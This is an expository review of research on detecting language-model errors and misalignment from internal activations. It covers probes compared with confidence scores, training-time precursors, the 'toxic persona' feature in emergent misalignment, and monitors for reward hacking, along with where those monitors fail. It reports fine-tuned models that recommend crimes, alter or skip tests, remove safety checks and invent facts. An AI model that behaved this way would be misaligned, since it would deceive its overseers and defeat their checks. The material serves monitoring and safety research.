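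The title refers to another experiment, in which the models answered each question 30 times and a probe chose the answer it scored as most likely to be right. On some kinds of question that a model usually got wrong, the probe's choices were 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those made by the usual methods. The activations could therefore help identify a right answer that the model rarely gave.

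In the same paper, Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task usually did better than chance on another, but had little advantage over the best token-score method unless the tasks needed similar skills. The better-than-chance results therefore may not reflect a general signal of truth. Probes were also poor at recognising questions on which a model kept repeating the same wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers. Operators can already detect the second kind by checking whether sampled answers agree, so they most need help with the first, where the probes did worse.

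One explanation, proposed in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), is that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling facts about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. For example, a model that has read a great deal about a singer who lived in Paris might wrongly answer that she was born there. Because the model has recalled a real association, its activations resemble those behind a correct answer. On such errors, detectors that used the internal states of Llama models had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69.

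### Removing confidence from a probe's score

Carmichael measured the overlap between probes and confidence on next-token prediction, where the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The text came from Wikipedia, and the procedure has five steps:

1. For each token, record the *loss*, the pretraining penalty that rises as the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Also record the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activations at one layer.
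2. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the top probability and the activation size.
3. Mark every token whose loss is higher than the regression predicts.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the mark from the activations.
5. On new text, calculate the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, after removing whatever the top probability and activation size explain in each.

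Suppose the model gives its top choice for the next token a probability of 90% at two places in a text, and the activations are the same size at both. At the first, the top choice is right and the loss is 0.11. At the second, the model gave the actual next token only 2%, so the loss is 3.91. The regression predicts the same loss for both, perhaps 0.4, so step 3 marks only the second. Confidence is the same in both cases, so a probe that can separate them must be using other information.

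A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows how much of the correlation remained for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and for the newer Qwen2.5-7B.

| Accounted for | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.514 | 0.650 |
| Top probability and activation size | 0.289 | 0.240 |
| Those two and the entropy of the output | 0.211 | 0.103 |

Accounting for the top probability and activation size produced an average reduction of 60.3% across all 14 models, from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of the reduction came from the top probability.

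The correlation that remained for GPT-2 was not an artifact of the method, since probes trained on randomly shuffled marks had a correlation of only 0.014. Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer's activations, which determine the output. After controlling for that network's predictions, the top probability and activation size, the correlation was still 0.140. So an earlier layer held some information about the loss that the network could not recover from the final layer.

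But the last row of the table shows that the result can depend on how confidence is measured. Entropy is also an output-level signal, and including it removed more than half of what remained for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who compared a probe only with the top probability would overestimate what the probe adds for that model.

### Counting the extra errors

A correlation doesn't show how many more errors a probe would catch, so Carmichael had a confidence monitor and a probe each flag the 20% of cases it scored as riskiest, then counted the errors that only the probe flagged. The paper's abstract describes the result as about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring misses, but its tables give the result as a share of all errors, including those the confidence monitor caught.

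In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical exam questions and got about 400 wrong. Each monitor flagged 200 questions. The probe was the only monitor to flag 13.4% of the wrong answers, or about 54. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, this share was between 10.9% and 13.4%.

A second monitor would catch some errors that the first missed even if it flagged questions at random. If the confidence monitor did at least as well as chance, its 200 flags caught between 80 and 200 of the 400 errors and missed between 200 and 320. Randomly flagging a fifth of all questions would catch about a fifth of those missed errors, or 40 to 64, a range that includes the 54 extra errors.

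The probe's count of 54 is within that range, so it does not show that the probe was better than random flags. Carmichael acknowledges not calculating a random baseline for these tasks. For GPT-2's next-token predictions, where a baseline is available, the probe alone caught 14.9% of errors, and random flags would have caught 13.0%.

A second monitor also creates more work. In the medical example, the operator might have to check up to 400 answers instead of 200. Those extra checks could have gone to the next 200 answers in the confidence ranking. At every flag rate tested, real errors made up a larger share of the answers flagged by confidence than of those flagged by the probe.

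Carmichael also tested the probes on fluent falsehoods that three models stated with high confidence. The AUROCs were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556, so the probes hardly helped with the errors that confidence scores are most likely to miss. The probes had been trained on next-token prediction on Wikipedia, not on these questions. A probe trained on labelled answers might do better.

### Models that lose the signal as they improve

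In some models, the probe's correlation almost disappeared after Carmichael accounted for the top probability and activation size. The clearest evidence comes from Pythia, a series of open models trained on the same text by nearly the same method. Each model has saved copies available from different points in training.

Six Pythia sizes had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. The two sizes with 24 layers and 16 *attention heads* (the parallel parts of an attention block) had correlations of about 0.10, as did a version of the larger one trained on the same text with duplicates removed. Carmichael treats 0.15 or less as too low to be a usable signal.

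The saved copies show how the signal changed. The table compares two models with activation lists of the same length. *Perplexity* is *e* to the power of the average loss, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Training step | 1B correlation | 1B perplexity | 1.4B correlation | 1.4B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139.4 | 0.314 | 136.3 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
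| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

Both models had the signal early in training and lost most of it by step 16,000. The smaller model recovered it, but the larger one, with 24 layers and 16 heads, did so only briefly, even though it ended up predicting better. A developer watching only the loss would have seen steady improvement and no sign that the probe had stopped working.

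The Pythia comparison is controlled, because the models share their training text and most of their training method, but it leaves several explanations open. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show which matters. It also includes very few training runs, and the temporary recovery at step 64,000 suggests that the correlation can vary considerably from one saved copy to the next.

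Comparisons between companies' models are only observational, because the models differ in training data and methods as well as architecture. The correlation was 0.263 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads, and activation vectors of the same length, yet their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. The paper's title, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, is therefore too strong as a general claim. Architecture may determine whether the signal remains after one training method, but another method can change the outcome.

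These results also concern only one signal, the unexpected loss on the next token. Llama 3.1 8B scored poorly here, but Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted arithmetic errors almost perfectly in that model, among others.

### Three newer detectors

Newer detectors use more of the model's internal state than a linear probe on one token does. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a small network that reads the final layer's activations across the whole answer. It also reads the attention maps, which record how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size and outputs a probability that the answer is right. It has about 5 million parameters and leaves the answering model unchanged.

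To train it, Ghasemabadi and Niu collected answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions and labelled them right or wrong automatically. These were the AUROCs for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model tested:

| Test | Token entropy | Probe on one answer token | Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Trivia | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Academic questions | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

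On mathematics, Gnosis was nearly as accurate with the first 40% of the answer as with the whole answer. Its lead was smaller for the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On trivia answers from that model, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for token entropy.

Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with confidence scores but did not test what it adds to them. The comparison also favours Gnosis, because token entropy is a single number that needs little or no training, while Gnosis was trained on tens of thousands of labelled answers. Gnosis could also have computed a good confidence score from the final layer's activations, since these determine the output probabilities. A fairer comparison would be with a network of similar size trained on the token probabilities of the whole answer.

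Gnosis may also have learned which questions are difficult. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.93 on mathematics when it judged a larger model from the same family, close to the 0.96 of a version trained for the larger model. This may be because both models fail on the same hard problems.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used a stronger confidence baseline. It studied agents that solve tasks over up to ten turns by running Bash commands, querying SQL databases or writing Python. One detector, an action probe, averages the final layer's activations at the end of each action and predicts whether the whole task will succeed. The other uses 28 measures of how the activations change from one stage to the next.

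They compared these with the average token probability and with a classifier trained on 48 features of how token probabilities change over the task. The AUROCs for the largest of three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, were:

| Tasks | Average token probability | 48 confidence features | Activation movement | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash (200) | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| SQL (1,014) | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
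| Python (971) | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |

On the SQL tasks, the action probe's lead was 0.218 over the simple average of confidence but only 0.099 over the 48 confidence features. Much of its apparent advantage over confidence therefore came from the simple average making poor use of the confidence data. The action probe still beat the 48 features in eight of nine combinations of model and task, which is reasonable evidence that activations contain information that output confidence lacks. The movement measures beat those features in only five combinations.

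Mammen and colleagues did not train a classifier on the two kinds of signal together, so their study doesn't measure how much activations add either. The action probe uses the activations just before the model turns them into output, and these may also encode which command the agent ran and what kind of task it faced. A classifier that used the text of the agent's commands might have found some of the same clues.

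A robot's movements can still look plausible after it has drifted too far to complete its task. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for signs of this drift in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, a black rectangle over part of the camera image reduced the model's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 attempts.

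The researchers trained a linear probe on one layer to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within the failed attempts, the probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. As an output-level comparison, they measured action disagreement, which is how much the robot's chosen movements varied when they shifted the image slightly several times. This measure had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

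This study did not control for confidence either. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, so comparing the activations with the token probabilities would have been a natural test. Mahato and Ren say their results do not show that activations add information beyond the camera image or other signals from the robot's actions.

The 0.972 is also probably too high an estimate for new situations, because the training and test attempts shared the same tasks and starting positions. Some failures were timeouts, so a probe that recognised the late stages of an attempt could score well without detecting a fault. When the disturbance was a shifted camera image instead of a black rectangle, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

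### Adding activations to a full set of output signals

The main result of *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) is how much activations add to an error detector that already uses other signals, a comparison these three studies leave out. Li, Ma and Wang first built the best detector they could without activations, combining the question, the answer's content and format, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples. They then added the score of a linear probe and measured the change.

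The experiments used two tasks from computer security. In the recall task, a model read a description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. An error was a number that did not exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test.

| Model and task | Output signals | Activations | Both | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
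| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The activations detected errors best on the recall task, but they added little there because the output signals were already close to perfect. This was partly because the same invented numbers could appear in both the training and test data. A search of the catalogue would also have caught every invented number. On the multiple-choice test, the activations detected errors less accurately but improved more on the output signals.

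The activations added less value when the output signals were better. The detector in the table used only the text of the chosen option, although Llama usually explained its choice. When Li and colleagues also gave the detector the full response, the added value fell from 0.060 to 0.039, but the combined detector performed about as well as before. When they removed the token probabilities and agreement, the added value rose and the combined detector performed worse. A large added value can therefore simply reflect poor output signals.

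Activations added more for Llama-3.1-8B than for Qwen2.5-7B, even though Carmichael's signal was nearly absent in the Llama model and still present in the Qwen model. The two studies measured different kinds of error, so a poor result on next-token prediction is not a good reason to rule out probes for a model.

Even without token probabilities, features of an answer's text can detect reasoning failures nearly as well as probes of a model's hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on long solutions to hard mathematics problems written by two Qwen3 models. It compared them with a detector that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or went back a step. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text features.

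Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe was using information in the activations, and this probe fell short. Adding its score to the text features still improved the predictions. Activations had a slightly larger lead in predicting whether a wrong solution came from a problem beyond the model's ability or from a single step that spoiled a promising attempt. That lead was 0.055 for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller, so only the larger model's result met the threshold.

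Question difficulty may also explain a probe's success, and comparing the probe with output confidence may not reveal this. If a model fails most problems that need four steps and solves most that need two, a probe can predict many errors just by recognising the four-step problems, and counting the steps would predict the same errors.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared token confidence with a probe of internal activations in a small model that runs its layers four times for every token. The model solved logic puzzles, and the probe read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, versus 0.515 for token confidence.

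On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, however, token confidence combined with simple facts about each puzzle predicted success about as well as the activations did. Adding the activations raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

To fully control for difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, so it had learned more than which puzzles were hard. But a language model trained on the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of this information was also in the text.

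The probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold when agreement among several complete answers to the same puzzle was already available. However, the probe needed only the first 48 tokens of one answer, while measuring agreement requires generating several full answers. A probe that adds no information can still be useful if it gives the same warning sooner or with less compute.

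## Failures that form during training before tests show them

A warning can also come before a model is finished. Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training and test some of them. If an internal measurement revealed a developing fault while the test scores still looked normal, the developer could stop the run or remove the bad data before anyone used the model.

### What counts as a precursor

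A *precursor* is an internal change that comes before a change in behaviour and helps to cause it. Suppose a developer *fine-tunes* a customer-service model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. At step 300 an internal measurement jumps, and at step 700 the model starts insulting customers. The jump could be one of three things:

| Kind of change | Relation to the insults | How to recognise it |
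|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Helps to cause them | Undoing the change prevents or reduces the insults |
| Correlate | Has the same cause, such as rude transcripts in the training data | It tends to precede insults, but undoing it does not reduce them |
| Dead end | None | It is just as common in runs where no insults follow |

Timing alone can't show whether an internal change causes a failure or only accompanies it. To find out, the developer has to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes, and also needs training runs in which nothing went wrong for comparison. A change that only accompanies the failure can still serve as an alarm, as a falling barometer does for a storm, but it may stop working when circumstances change.

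### A network that suddenly learned to add

The clearest example of a precursor comes from a tiny network, where it preceded an improvement rather than a failure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

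The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds the angles. For a number *a*, it computes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two numbers using a standard identity:

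cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network scores each possible answer *c* using cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is right. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores for five frequencies. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores lower at others.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could use two measurements to look for it in earlier checkpoints. *Excluded loss* is the network's error on the training pairs after they remove the five frequencies from its output. Removing them raises the error only a little if the network has memorised its answers, but a lot if it adds angles. *Restricted loss* is the error when they keep only those frequencies.

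| Passes through the data | Ordinary loss | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

For about 8,000 passes, the network was therefore building a general method that did not show in its test results. Those results improved suddenly when training removed the memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, and the network could add angles with smaller weights than it needed for memorising.

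The frequencies also meet the causal part of the definition. Removing any one of the five from the finished network greatly increased its error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

But the researchers could not know which frequencies to measure until they had the finished network. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the improvement would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting models, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished model and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

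### Predicting the jump

Later studies looked for early signals. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes 13 runs of small networks on a language task called SCAN, 12 of which eventually generalised. In all 11 runs where the researchers could detect a rise in their geometric measure, the rise came before the improvement, often long before. But only one run never generalised, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

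*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) used a better test, with 12 training runs that never generalised and five that did. The signal could also be high in runs that never generalised, and lowering the alarm threshold gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that one of its own indicators failed a confirmation test.

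### Internal changes that lead nowhere visible

Language models also change internally while their scores stay flat. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints of a model after 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. The two checkpoints performed equally well, but new internal features had kept appearing between them. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) found that three models reorganised internally during fine-tuning while their refusal rate on harmful requests stayed at only 2% to 3%.

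Whether a change appears to affect behaviour can depend on how behaviour is measured. In the fine-tuning study, the models' next-token probabilities shifted although their refusal rate did not. A useful monitor has to pick out the changes that matter, and knowing what the changes represent helps with that.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a model uses it for many purposes. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that describes a list of activations as a combination of a few *features*. Each feature is a fixed pattern across the whole list. Researchers use one in three steps:

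1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time.
3. They read the passages in which each feature is strongest and give it a name.

Suppose a model has only two activations and the dictionary contains the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.8, 2.4) could be described as 1.8 of A plus 2.4 of B, or as 3 of C. Training favours descriptions that use few patterns, so the autoencoder would output feature C at a strength of 3. If C is strongest in sarcastic passages, researchers might call it the sarcasm feature, although the name is only their interpretation.

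### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to investigate emergent misalignment. This effect led a copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice to recommend robbing a bank. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives a stricter definition than most. The prompt and the content of the misconduct must both fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and a loss of ability must not explain the misconduct. Dangerous advice about brakes from the car model would not count.

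The autoencoder had about 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues measured the average strength of each on 44 test prompts, before and after GPT-4o's training on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 whose strength had risen most. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly. The researchers called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature because the texts that activated it most were usually quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison.

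The researchers then fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. With 5% bad data, or 300 examples, the feature was substantially stronger, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for insecure code.

The feature also rose in a copy of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 coding answers that cheated, for example by altering or skipping the tests. This copy scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but it did worse than a non-cheating copy on three others. It was more likely to give confident answers that required tools it did not have, to remove safety checks, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. The rise therefore reflected real problems that the misalignment test had missed.

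### Steering as a test of cause

Wang and colleagues used steering to test whether the feature caused misalignment. Adding the toxic persona pattern to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting the pattern from the activations of misaligned copies reduced such answers. The researchers kept the changes small enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

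The steering results are good evidence that the feature can influence misconduct, but they come from large changes made to finished models. They don't show that the feature's small rise at 5% bad data had any effect, or that it led to the misalignment at higher shares. A direct test would suppress the feature throughout training on bad data. If misalignment still developed, the early rise would be either a correlate or only one of several causes. That outcome is plausible, because steering with any of the other nine features also produced misalignment.

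In the coding experiment, adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o increased sabotage of safety checks and invented facts, but not false answers to questions that required missing tools. A separate "deception" feature had more effect on those false answers, so the toxic persona feature can't account for everything the cheating model did.

### Whether the alarm comes early

The result at 5% compares separately trained models, not points in a single training run. It shows that the feature responds to a smaller amount of bad data than the misalignment test does. To give a developer time to act, the feature must also respond earlier than the test within one run.

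A model can also score 0% and still misbehave on rare occasions. If it misbehaved in one response out of 200, a test with one response to each of the 44 prompts would find no misconduct about 80% of the time. A larger behavioural test might therefore have closed part of the gap.

*Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, an exploratory post about two small Llama models, describes a similar gap. When 5% of the training data was bad medical advice, the activations had moved 28% of the way from those of a model trained on good advice to those of one trained only on bad advice. Its author's best set of prompts revealed meaningful misalignment only when bad advice reached 50% of the data. The 28% is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two harmless fine-tuned models would be, because any two fine-tuned models differ somewhat.

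In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) directly measured the timing of emergent misalignment in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they found seven patterns of activation linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far its average activations had moved along each pattern. A statistical model used these seven numbers to estimate the rate of misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate of misaligned answers was above 6%.

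On training data that the monitor had not seen, it missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged five of 251 safe ones. A monitor that used only the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. But the trait monitor rarely gave advance notice:

| First alarm, compared with visible misalignment | Dangerous runs |
|---|---|
| At an earlier checkpoint | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
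| At a later checkpoint | 4 |

The monitor's average lead was 0.4 training steps. A short lead is unsurprising because Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate misalignment at the current checkpoint, not a future one. A monitor trained to predict the misalignment rate 50 steps later might do better, if the activations contain that information. For now, the main benefit is that recording activations on 115 prompts takes much less compute than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint, so a developer could run the full behavioural test only when the monitor raises an alarm.

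These failures may also form too suddenly to leave much time to detect them. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a study in which directions linked to misalignment emerged rapidly during training, with an abrupt rotation in the parameters the model was learning.

### False alarms in ordinary training

Harmless fine-tuning can move a model's activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. Safe training moved Llama's activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen's 65% as far. Distance alone would have been a poor basis for an alarm. The full pattern of seven numbers was much more informative, and the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints in this experiment.

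In the main experiment, the monitor raised no alarm in any of the 12 runs that stayed below the 6% limit. All 12 used the same number-sequence data, so they were not a fair sample of harmless training. Even in a fair sample, zero alarms in 12 runs would be consistent with false alarms in up to 22% of runs. A company preparing a chatbot for release mixes many subjects and training methods, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for these monitors in that setting.

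The monitor was also less reliable under conditions unlike those it was calibrated for. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study was a relatively easy case, because they already knew what misconduct to look for, a grading model could recognise it, and they compared copies of one model before and after brief, narrow training. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that rose most when they looked only at the training examples, without the misalignment test. A developer could have found it by reading about those 100 features, but would still have had to guess which ones mattered.

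Other comparisons suggest that the search can easily fail. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested tools for finding what narrow fine-tuning had changed in ten models. Three methods based on sparse autoencoders each found a feature with a demonstrated effect on behaviour in only four to six of the models. The paper's own method, designed for such comparisons, found one in all ten.

### Other explanations for emergent misalignment

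Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each.

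GPT-4o gave an extreme rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning itself.

After one large Qwen model was trained on insecure code, the differences between characters in its activations varied along fewer dimensions. At the last layer, the effective number of dimensions was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point, and each kind of code was used in only one training run.

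The two explanations can both be true. If Costa and Vicente are right, the toxic persona feature may rise because the model has taken on a villain's character or because it no longer separates characters properly. They measured models only after training, so they can't tell which change comes first. They recommend tracking both during training, with harmless runs for comparison.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) suggests that, whatever role characters play, misconduct spreads beyond its original subject partly because general misalignment is easier to learn. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but the researchers had to add a penalty to training to get this result. General misalignment achieved a lower loss than the narrow kind and was more robust to disturbances.

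*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 correct examples almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. The later study found a similarly quick recovery at first, but traced it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. With those differences removed, repeated training could make the models misaligned and aligned again. The study found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. This is in tension with the strong results of Nghiem and colleagues, and monitors need testing on data that varies in superficial ways such as length.

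### Monitoring reward hacking during generation

Other monitors check for the effects of bad training while a model generates text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) made two versions of each of three small models, one trained on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions using sparse-autoencoder features at each token, and averaged its scores over each answer.

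They tested the monitor on new versions trained with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. Its average score generally rose with that share. Its decisions agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

When the models reasoned in writing, the score was highest near the start for Llama but rose towards the end for Qwen. Llama's early peak looks like a warning before the answer appears, but this is uncertain because the classifier's training labels marked every token from the reward-hacking version as reward hacking, even in harmless sentences. The monitor may therefore detect how a model was trained rather than what it is about to do. Comparing honest and cheating answers from the same version would help separate these possibilities.

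In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor before the failure existed. Another language model wrote examples of cheating on coding tasks, considering a cheat but rejecting it, and solving the task honestly. The researchers ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never cheated, and trained the monitor on the resulting activations. They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to cheat during 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

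The monitor separated cheating tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged all 553 responses with a cheat in the final answer and 14 without one. A language model judge found reasoning about cheating in ten of those 14, so some of these false alarms may have been useful. The researchers also used the monitor to guide training, which kept cheating near zero even when training lasted twice as long.

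The monitor avoids one weakness of the toxic persona study because it did not require anyone to see the model misbehave first. But someone still had to anticipate the failure and describe it in examples. The result also shows only that the monitor could detect cheating once it had appeared, not that it could predict during training that cheating would appear.

### Screening the training data

Checking data before training does not always prevent these failures. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that data with little effect by itself can create a hidden fault when combined with harmless data, so testing each dataset separately can miss the danger.

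*From Data to Behavior* (2026) compares several ways of predicting unintended behaviour before training. For one Qwen model, a keyword-based screen and a meaning-based screen both predicted a rate of 0% for a behaviour that reached 63.4% after training. The paper's own method predicted 23.2%. That prediction would have alerted a developer who expected none of the behaviour, but a developer willing to accept a rate of 25% would have approved the data.

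## Where internal monitors fail

Suppose a model is splitting a restaurant bill and copies the price of the wine as 46 instead of 64. A probe reads its activations and raises an alarm. For the alarm to lead to a correct bill, four separate things have to be true:

| Property | In the restaurant example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A probe can tell from the activations that a price is wrong | It recognises wrong prices in new bills |
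| Use | That information affects what the model writes next | Changing it in the activations changes the answer |
| Prediction | Alarms are more common when the final total is wrong | Alarm scores separate wrong totals from right ones |
| Benefit | Responding to alarms produces more correct bills | A trial with and without the response |

A probe that recognises difficult questions may predict errors well even if it reads nothing that causes them. Even an accurate warning won't improve the answer if the model can't fix its mistake. Steering gave good evidence that the model uses the toxic persona feature, but many probe studies test only whether a probe can decode information or predict errors.

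### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

Goel and colleagues used their 1,400 arithmetic solutions to measure decoding, prediction and benefit separately. The 900 corrupted solutions covered five kinds of error: a result off by one, the wrong operation, the wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage wrongly subtracted from 100. The error appeared in what looked like the model's own earlier work, and the model had to continue from it.

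The table gives AUROCs for the five model variants. The output signals were six measures of token probability, such as entropy.

| Model | Probe, error present | Best output signal, error present | Probe, final answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
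| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

Probes trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth had an AUROC above 0.91 in every model, so they had learned more than the signs of particular errors. But much of the evidence may have been in the text itself. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the average of the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, had an AUROC of about 0.91, so a program that read only the text might also have found many of the errors.

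The models' stated confidence did not help identify errors. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models gave only two values, one at each end of the scale, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable. The four variants without reasoning never hedged in 258 outputs each.

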